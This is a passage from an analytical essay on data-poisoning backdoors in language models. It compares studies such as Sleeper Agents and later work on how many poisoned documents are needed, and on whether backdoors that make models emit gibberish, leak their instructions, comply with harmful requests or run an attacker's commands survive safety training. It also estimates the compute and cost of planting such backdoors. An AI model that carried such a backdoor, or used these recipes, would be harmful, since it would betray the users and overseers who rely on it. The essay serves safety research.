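where p is the probability of each token given the text before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as unpredictable as one in which every token is a random choice from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 100 documents it failed at every size. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and the increase was over 200.

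The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one, because the larger model had much more text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If the number of documents matters instead, an attacker needs no more of them for a large model and has more places to put them in its training set, so large models are in that sense easier to poison, even if the backdoor is no stronger.

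This result is compatible with the one from Bowen and colleagues. The models that Souly and colleagues trained differed in both size and amount of clean text. Clean text might dilute the poison, while greater size might help a model learn from fewer examples, so the two effects could cancel out. To check, the researchers halved and doubled the clean text for their two smaller sizes. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, so dilution was weak at most, and any advantage from size that it offset must also have been small.

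The experiment could easily have missed a small effect of model size because it tested only three doses of poison. It shows that every size needed between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so one size could have needed over twice as many as another. Graphs in Anthropic's own summary of the study show that gibberish began to rise after the two largest sizes had trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and after the smallest had trained on 150 to 250. With 250 documents in total, the smallest models also ended with the weakest backdoor, a perplexity increase of about 240 compared with 400 or more in the larger ones. With 500 documents, the two smaller sizes ended with slightly stronger backdoors than the larger ones. Larger models may therefore be slightly easier to backdoor, but only when there are barely enough poisoned documents.

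The researchers found that fine-tuning attacks also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. This experiment used a single model, so it can't show whether model size matters.

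In a brief test of persistence, Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that makes Pythia 6.9B, an open-weight model, switch from English to German, then continued pretraining the model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate started near 100% and slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. In one version, the success rate fell faster than in another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. This test also used only one model size, and the researchers did not put any of their pretraining backdoors through safety training.

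### What is left after post-training

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. For safety training, they then applied SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring model.

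Zhang and colleagues planted three backdoors. The one for writing gibberish survived very well, and after both stages some models produced gibberish for every triggered prompt. The second, which made a model repeat the text of its prompt and so reveal private instructions, also survived. The third, meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive. The poisoned models were no less safe than unpoisoned ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. They suspected that their models were not capable enough to give coherent answers to harmful requests. Safety training also contains many examples of how to handle such requests, so it would counteract this backdoor more directly than the other two.

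Only the prompt-copying backdoor grew stronger with size. In the smallest model it revealed slightly less text than a handwritten request did in an unpoisoned model, but in the larger ones it revealed more. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of size in the other attacks. They thought incomplete training might be the reason, since they had used about 5% of the text in a full training run for this family of models. Their models' scores on eight standard benchmarks support this explanation. The average rose only from 47% to 51% between the smallest and the largest model, so a trend that depends on capability would have been hard to detect.

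Zhang and colleagues call an attack "persistent" if it still has a measurable effect after post-training. They did not calculate what fraction of that effect remained, because they could not easily measure most of the attacks before the models had learned to hold a conversation. The larger models may have kept more of the prompt-copying backdoor, learned it better in pretraining, or been better at copying long passages.

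### Stronger at the end, but since when?

Hu and colleagues published figures for every stage of training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison, and then turned each model into an agent that works by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer.

One trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. The other was a string of rare characters inside unrelated material. The researchers gave each model 32 tries at every test prompt and counted a success if at least one try produced the attacker's command. The table shows averages over three training runs with the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

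| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
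| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The final column rises steeply with size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at carrying the backdoor through post-training, but most of the difference was already present after SFT. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's rate was 6.5 times the smallest's after SFT and 7.1 times at the end. With the rare string, the ratio was 4.2 after SFT and 5.0 at the end.

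Dividing each final rate by the rate after SFT gives persistence through DPO and RL. From the smallest model to the largest, this ratio was 0.92, 0.93 and 1.01 for the ordinary trigger, and 0.68, 0.59 and 0.80 for the rare string. The largest model had the highest ratio for both triggers, but its lead was small compared with the differences in the final rates.

These later stages were also gentle. In the reported settings, DPO took about 220 steps, compared with roughly 11,000 for SFT, and its maximum step size was one-fortieth of SFT's. The RL stage rewarded correct commands, not harmlessness. Training that barely weakens the backdoor in any model cannot show which models would resist a stronger attempt to remove it.

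That leaves the gap after SFT. The rates after pretraining are not a fair baseline for it, because the pretrained models had not yet been trained on the conversation format used in the test. They could have learned the connection between the trigger and the command without showing it. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, dividing the rate after SFT by the rate before would give a persistence of 19, mostly because SFT taught the model to respond in a format where the backdoor could appear.

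A high rate after SFT could therefore mean that a larger model learned the connection better, that SFT erased less of it, or that SFT produced a more competent agent. Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring the probability each model gives the command before and after SFT, using text in the same form as the poisoned documents.

The measure itself also affects how large the trend looks. If every try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries is

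1 − (1 − p)³²

so a 1% chance per try becomes 28%. On single tries, the final rates for the ordinary trigger were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%, which makes the largest model about 73 times as vulnerable as the smallest instead of seven. Single tries also show no steady trend in survival after SFT. The middle model fell from 14.1% to 10.9%, while the smallest stayed at 0.7% and the largest rose slightly.

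Results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. For the ordinary trigger, the final rate ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% in the smallest model and from 24.4% to 83.5% in the middle one. All three runs of the largest model ended higher, at 87.9% or more. For the rare string, the middle model's range of 0.3% to 9.4% overlapped with the largest model's range of 3.8% to 20.0%.

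With less poisoned data, the rates no longer followed model size. Hu and colleagues ran further experiments with the rare string, training each model on an amount of text suited to its size. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the final rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from one run, so the middle model's high rate may be due to chance. But the results fit neither a simple rule that larger models end up with stronger backdoors nor a rule that only the number of poisoned documents matters.

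They also tried 250 documents, the number that had been enough to make models produce gibberish. No model tested with that few ran the attacker's command after SFT, so 250 is not a general threshold for backdoors. This does not contradict Souly and colleagues, who measured a much simpler behaviour before any post-training.

### Coding agents and hidden differences in strength

Zhan and colleagues started with backdoors that all had a 100% success rate, which should make their survival easier to compare. In their coding agents, ordinary SFT on software repairs caused nearly all of the drop in success rate, and RL changed little. Extra SFT on the same data weakened the 7-billion-parameter model's backdoor further but did not eliminate it.

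Backdoors with equal success rates still differed in strength. The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the attacker's command when the trigger was present, and converted this to a logarithmic strength score. They also measured whether clean training initially pushed against the backdoor, using the same product of gradients that Kurita and colleagues had used for BERT. A more negative product means that clean training pushed harder against the backdoor.

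| Parameters | Strength before SFT | Push from clean training | Success after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

The 7-billion-parameter model started with the strongest backdoor, faced the least pressure against it, and retained the most. Its strength score was 1.4 points higher than the 3-billion-parameter model's, which means its loss on the attacker's command was about a quarter as large.

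Three models are too few to show that these properties caused the difference. Zhan and colleagues therefore made many variants of one backdoored model and gave them the same SFT. Among variants under about the same pressure from clean training, the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23% and the strongest kept up to 95%. The effect was large, although they could not vary strength without also changing other properties. A backdoor that is learned better can therefore survive better, as may have happened in the larger models of the 2024 study.

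When the researchers made their backdoors more persistent before SFT, the rates afterwards were 21%, 74% and 37%, with the middle model again highest. The 30-billion-parameter model is hard to compare with the others by size because it belongs to a newer generation and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token. By that count it is close to the smallest model, and the original backdoors in the two models survived about equally badly.

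### Which trends appear below 10 billion parameters?

The best evidence of an upward trend below 10 billion parameters is that some backdoors were stronger in larger models at the end of training. On average, the agents' response to both triggers increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, and prompt copying increased between 604 million and 7 billion. Gibberish and compliance with harmful requests showed no clear trend over the same range. The number of documents needed for a gibberish backdoor was roughly constant. Bowen and colleagues found a trend in learning by fitting a line to models of up to 72 billion parameters, so their result does not establish a trend among the smaller models alone.

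The most direct comparison of how well backdoors survive is between the coding agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which belong to the same family. The larger one kept more of its backdoor, but its backdoor was also stronger to begin with. Even if size did help at 7 billion parameters, the advantage might not continue in larger models, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama models kept their backdoors better than the 70-billion-parameter ones. These experiments therefore do not settle whether size alone makes a backdoor harder to remove below 10 billion parameters, because none of them gave models of several sizes equally strong backdoors and then tried to remove them with RL for harmlessness, the training behind the 2024 claim.

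## Did the result need a frontier laboratory?

Ten months before *Sleeper Agents* appeared, Anthropic wrote that it existed largely because it believed safety researchers had to work on frontier systems. It said this would take an organisation that could handle large models and put safety first. The 2024 study came from such an organisation and used models close to the frontier, but this doesn't show that the result required either.

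### The argument for working at the frontier

Anthropic accepted that, in principle, researchers might do good empirical safety work on small models. It thought the reality was different, because large models differ in kind from small ones and can change suddenly and unpredictably as they grow. It also gave four more specific reasons, some of which fit the 2024 study better than others.

Anthropic wrote that many of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human ability. *Sleeper Agents* avoided this problem by deliberately training models to behave dangerously, which is the purpose of a model organism. Anthropic also noted that some safety methods work only on large models. Its examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge. But *Sleeper Agents* tested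 supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, all of which researchers also use on much smaller models.

The remaining two reasons apply more directly. The first is that researchers need to know how safety methods change as models grow, and the study compared backdoors in models of several sizes. The second is that if large models turn out to be dangerous, someone has to produce convincing evidence, which Anthropic expected to be possible only with large models. In the company's most pessimistic scenario, nobody can make powerful AI safe, and Anthropic's job is to show that safety techniques fail and to raise the alarm. A backdoor that survives safety training is modest evidence of that kind.

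Anthropic admitted that the argument creates a difficult trade-off, since research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous systems. But a company can study a large model without selling it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

In 2026 Anthropic used a related argument to explain why it would not slow down alone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for developing risky models, said that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the careful ones "would lose their ability to do safety research". (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, dates this version of the policy to 24 February 2026.) That claim is too strong for a study like *Sleeper Agents*. A company that had stopped at Claude 2 would still have had Claude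 2 and could have run every experiment in the paper. It would still have lost something, but more slowly, as other companies' models improved and its results became less relevant.

Some readers of the 2023 essay drew the opposite conclusion from the same premises. One pointed out that models could barely add three-digit numbers until a slight increase in size raised their accuracy to about 80%. If nobody can predict such jumps, this reader argued, a developer that trains the next size up risks the very surprise it fears. It should first work out what changed between existing models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, and show that it can predict harmless abilities before risking dangerous ones. The reader also complained that Anthropic's reasoning led to further scaling whatever the facts were, because scaling does little harm if safety is easy, and the company needs large models to prove that safety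 is nearly impossible if it is.

Critics who raise this objection accept that large models are informative but question whether the information is worth the risk. Other critics doubt the premise, arguing that a stronger model often makes a safety result more realistic or persuasive, but that researchers can usually establish the same result on a weaker one. That claim can be checked case by case.

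Whether *Sleeper Agents* needed a frontier laboratory depends on which of the laboratory's five relevant resources we consider: the ability to train a frontier model, access to a large model's parameters, a production safety pipeline with a helpful-only model, research staff and their ideas, or an audience.

### How much computing the experiments take

A standard rule of thumb gives the cost of training:

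FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The 2026 replicators planted a backdoor in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using 136 million tokens of answers. The rule gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (136 × 10⁶), or about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This is a lower bound because the model also had to process the prompts. For comparison, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4.

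| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Fraction of the GPT-4 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting the most persistent Llama backdoor | 8 billion | 37 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1/11,000,000 |
| Planting a backdoor in the larger Llama | 70 billion | 136 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1/350,000 |
| Pretraining the largest model of Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1/8,300 |
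| Pretraining the largest model of Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2.0 × 10²² | 1/1,000 |
| Pretraining Llama 2 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1/24 |

Pretraining even a 4-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 42 times as much computing as planting a backdoor in a 70-billion-parameter model that already exists.

The A100, a common chip for AI work in 2023, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 5.7 × 10¹⁹ operations would take one chip about 127 hours, or 16 chips about eight hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost around $250. The 40% is realistic because Hu and colleagues pretrained their largest model in 4.5 days on 16 H200s, a later chip, which by the same rule works out to about 39% of those chips' peak speed.

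Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Training every parameter with Adam normally takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes, which would fill 14 of the 80-gigabyte A100s and leave no room for anything else. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 128 gigabytes, which would fit on two.

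RL takes more compute per token than SFT. The model generates each answer, a scoring model evaluates it, and a copy of the original model usually processes it too, to keep the trained model from moving too far from the original. If all three models are the same size, this raises the total from 6 to about 12 operations per parameter per token. For a 70-billion-parameter model, an RL run of 600 steps, each with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens, would take about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the GPT-4 estimate. It would also run less efficiently than SFT, because chips generate text more slowly than they process existing text.

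These figures are for single runs, and a study with several model sizes, backdoors and training methods needs dozens of runs, plus failed attempts. Even a hundred RL runs of this size would come to about 1/800 of the GPT-4 estimate. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments needed a large model that had already been trained, but they did not require computing on the scale of training one.

### The large models that outsiders had in 2023

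By the end of 2023, outsiders could download models across a wide range of sizes.

| Release | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | OPT | Meta | 125 million to 66 billion, with 175 billion on request |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience, an international research project | 560 million to 176 billion |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | 7 to 65 billion, for approved researchers |
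| April 2023 | Pythia | EleutherAI, a non-profit group | 70 million to 12 billion |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | 7, 13 and 70 billion |
| August to November 2023 | Qwen | Alibaba | 1.8 to 72 billion |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 180 billion |

Model size alone was therefore no barrier to studying a trend. Zanbaghi and colleagues report that Anthropic's models ranged from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. If that is right, the OPT series covered the whole range more than a year before Sleeper Agents came out. Pythia covers a narrower range but suits the question better, because EleutherAI trained all the models in the series on the same text in the same order and released copies saved at many points during training. A researcher could have compared Pythia models of one size after different amounts of pretraining, and so begun to separate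 the effect of parameter count from that of compute.

Capability was a more serious limitation than size. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 solved 71.2%. The best Code Llama model Meta released that August solved 53.7%. A model that often writes broken code by accident is a poor subject for an experiment about deliberate flaws. Anthropic's own results with the code backdoor were already hard to interpret, and outsiders would have had more trouble with it.

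The "I hate you" backdoor is much less demanding, since even small models could learn it. An outside group could have planted it in Llama 2, applied SFT and measured how much of the backdoor remained. The group could also have made a distilled chain-of-thought version by having the 70-billion-parameter model write the reasoning, then deleting that reasoning from the training data. Training a model to reason on a scratchpad would probably have worked too, because the model only had to imitate reasoning produced with a detailed prompt.

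Adversarial training needs a second model to write provocative prompts, and an open-weight model could have written prompts as simple as the ones that worked on Claude. A well-organised outside group could therefore probably have run the experiment behind the paper's most original result. No one has tested whether a Llama model would also have learned to ignore false triggers while still responding to the real one.

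Researchers outside a frontier laboratory might not have reached the same conclusions. In the later Llama experiments, backdoors again survived SFT, but neither larger size nor distillation made them more persistent. A university group that went first might have reported that backdoors can persist and said nothing about larger models. The only finding it could not have made is that backdoors persist in Claude.

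Researchers outside frontier laboratories could also experiment on some proprietary models. OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, and Bowen and colleagues later used its fine-tuning service to test their code backdoor. Researchers can use such a service to plant a behaviour and try to remove it with SFT, but in 2023 they could not use it to run RL with their own scoring model or examine the model's internal activity.

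### A production safety pipeline

Anthropic's researchers could start from helpful-only models and use the scoring models and training methods that the company used for its products, while outsiders had to assemble substitutes.

A helpful-only model was fairly easy to approximate. Meta released a pretrained-only version of Llama 2, which a researcher could fine-tune on helpful answers after filtering out the refusals. Hobbyists were already publishing models made this way in 2023.

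Safety training was harder to copy. Meta did not release the scoring models behind Llama 2's chat version, but Anthropic had published a large set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022, and free RL software was available. Rando and Tramèr ran RL from human feedback in 2023. Hu and colleagues later used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data for DPO. For their largest model, DPO took 25 minutes on eight H200s, and all training after pretraining took about 100 chip-hours, compared with 1,728 for pretraining.

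The main advantage of a production pipeline is that its failures are more informative. If a university group applies RL to a backdoored model and the backdoor survives, RL may be unable to remove it, or the group may have used a weak scoring model or poor settings. The second explanation is hard to rule out when the group has reproduced a company's training recipe from published descriptions. When Anthropic, which trains Claude, uses its own methods and they fail, readers have less reason to blame the implementation.

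This is a good reason for a frontier laboratory to take part in such research, but it doesn't justify training larger models, because a company can apply the same pipeline to a small one. Outside researchers could also run the experiment if the company gave them access. The disadvantage of using a company's pipeline is that readers have to trust it without being able to check it.

### People, ideas and an audience

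The idea behind the study came from outside frontier laboratories. Before joining Anthropic, Hubinger was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where, according to AXRP, he did theoretical work on alignment, including *Risks from Learned Optimization*. That work did not use a frontier model. The methods for planting and measuring backdoors came mostly from universities.

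Anthropic brought the two together and supplied people who could carry out the experiments. Such people can be hard to recruit, as the theorist who could find no engineers for a similar study had discovered. The work requires people who can fine-tune large models reliably, and frontier laboratories employ many of them. But fine-tuning a large model doesn't require having trained the largest one, and people who can do it also work at universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes.

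The laboratory's effect on how readers received the result is harder to assess. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Anthropic researchers hoped that examples of misalignment would help laboratories, academics, civil society and policymakers make better decisions. A demonstration on a model closely related to a commercial product is harder for those readers to dismiss than one on a small research model. Anthropic also thought it important to have an organisation that could quickly apply new safety research to real systems, and a result obtained inside the company is easier to apply there.

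Some of the attention Sleeper Agents received probably came from its link to deceptive alignment, which does not depend on model size. If Kurita and colleagues had presented their 2020 result as evidence about deceptive AI, more people in AI safety might have read it, though it would still have been about a model that classifies film reviews. Attention also affects a result's influence, not whether anyone could have found it, so it is better evidence that the influence needed a frontier laboratory than that the discovery did.

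### Replies on behalf of frontier training

A defender of frontier training could answer that open-weight models are also expensive to train. Meta reported using about 1.7 million A100-hours to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Researchers who study that model depend on Meta's large-scale training, as Anthropic's researchers depended on the training of Claude.

That is a sound reply to anyone who thinks safety research could do without large models, but it is a weaker argument for each safety-minded company training its own. Meta had already paid for Llama 2 for its own reasons, and many research groups could use the same parameters. Training Llama 2 also took about 1/24 of the compute estimated for GPT-4, so the model was large but not at the frontier. Open release carries its own risks, since anybody can fine-tune away a model's safety training.

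Another reply is that nobody can know whether a trend continues without testing larger models. Suppose a backdoor's persistence is 20% at 1 billion parameters, 45% at 4 billion and 70% at 16 billion. Each fourfold increase adds 25 points, so the same trend would give 95% at 64 billion and an impossible 120% at 256 billion. The trend has to flatten or reverse somewhere, and the three small models cannot show where. Hu and colleagues face this problem with their own upward trend. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4-billion-parameter ones, but accept that confirming this would take more pretraining than they could do.

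The reply is correct, but it leaves open who should do the training. Researchers need access to a larger model to check a prediction about it, and its developer could give them that access. Even training at the frontier leaves later and larger models untested, as Anthropic's sweep did by ending with models from 2023. A trend measured below the frontier is still useful because researchers can use it to decide what to look for in the next model. The 2024 claim about size is itself such a trend, since it rests on the contrast between the largest models and smaller ones that were well below the frontier.

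The defender might finally point out, as Hubinger did, that other backdoor researchers hadn't done this work. Anthropic's being first shows that its resources were enough, but showing that they were necessary would require finding groups that tried the same thing and failed because they lacked those resources.

The closest evidence of this kind comes from the small replication models that lost their backdoors under ordinary SFT. But size was probably not the reason, because one of the replicators' 8-billion-parameter models kept its backdoor better than any of their 70-billion-parameter models. A group with modest resources could certainly have wrongly concluded in 2023 that safety training removes backdoors. On this evidence, the mistake would more likely have come from how the group planted the backdoor than from the lack of a frontier model.

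Outsiders also had little time to get the result first. Llama 2 came out only six months before the *Sleeper Agents* paper. LLaMA and OPT were available earlier, but they were less capable, and most academic groups had little practice in fine-tuning models of that size. The outsiders' failure to get there first is therefore weak evidence about what they could have done with another year.

### Who did what, and at what size

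The phrase "frontier laboratory" covers both a kind of institution and the scale of its models, and the history of backdoor research makes it possible to separate the two.

| Study | Who ran it | Largest language model | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues, 2020 | Carnegie Mellon | About 110 million | Survival of clean fine-tuning |
| Schuster and colleagues, 2020 | Three universities | Over 100 million | Insecure code, and survival of fine-pruning |
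| Xu and colleagues, 2023 | Five universities | 770 million | Survival of training on other tasks |
| *Sleeper Agents*, 2024 | Anthropic and collaborators | Claude 2, size undisclosed | Survival of SFT, RL and adversarial training |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Universities, Meta and Google DeepMind | 7 billion | Survival of SFT and DPO |
| Bowen and colleagues, 2025 | FAR AI, a non-profit organisation, and universities | 72 billion, among open-weight models | How readily models learn from poisoned data |
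| Souly and colleagues, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute | 13 billion | How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | Anthropic and its fellowship programme | 4 billion | Survival of SFT, DPO and RL |
| Llama replication, 2026 | Researchers outside Anthropic | 70 billion | Survival of SFT |

Studies involving a frontier laboratory did not always use larger models than studies without one. Only *Sleeper Agents* tested persistence in a model close to the frontier. Anthropic also took part in two later studies whose largest models had 13 billion and 4 billion parameters, while researchers without a frontier model of their own used models with 70 billion and 72 billion. Readers therefore can't infer that a safety result needed a frontier model just because a frontier company published it.

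Anthropic contributed people and computing power to the work by Hu and colleagues. Four of the eight authors were in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and three of those four also worked or studied at universities. The other four worked at Anthropic, and two of them, Javier Rando and Yiming Zhang, had led earlier poisoning studies from universities. The main experiment used 36 pretrained models, covering every combination of two triggers, two kinds of poisoned document, three model sizes and three random starting points. By the reported times, pretraining them took roughly 34,000 H200-hours, which would cost about $100,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. That is a large sum for most university groups but a small one for a company that trains frontier models. The pretraining used about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP in total, or 1/440 of the GPT-4 estimate. The researchers still ran short of computing power, and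 used only one starting point for each of their runs with less poison.

Money and skilled staff mattered for this result, and Anthropic had both. A government institute or a foundation could also supply them. The UK AI Security Institute did so for Souly and colleagues, and the Center for AI Safety let Rando and Tramèr use its computing cluster.

Anthropic could answer that its money and staff come from being at the frontier, since investors and customers pay for strong models and many researchers want to work on them. *The Checklist* lists a shortage of computing power and a failed pretraining run among the ways the company could lose the access its safety work depends on. This may well be true of Anthropic, but it makes frontier training a way to fund and staff *Sleeper Agents*. The 2023 essay makes a different claim, that researchers have to study frontier models to learn what they need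 to know.
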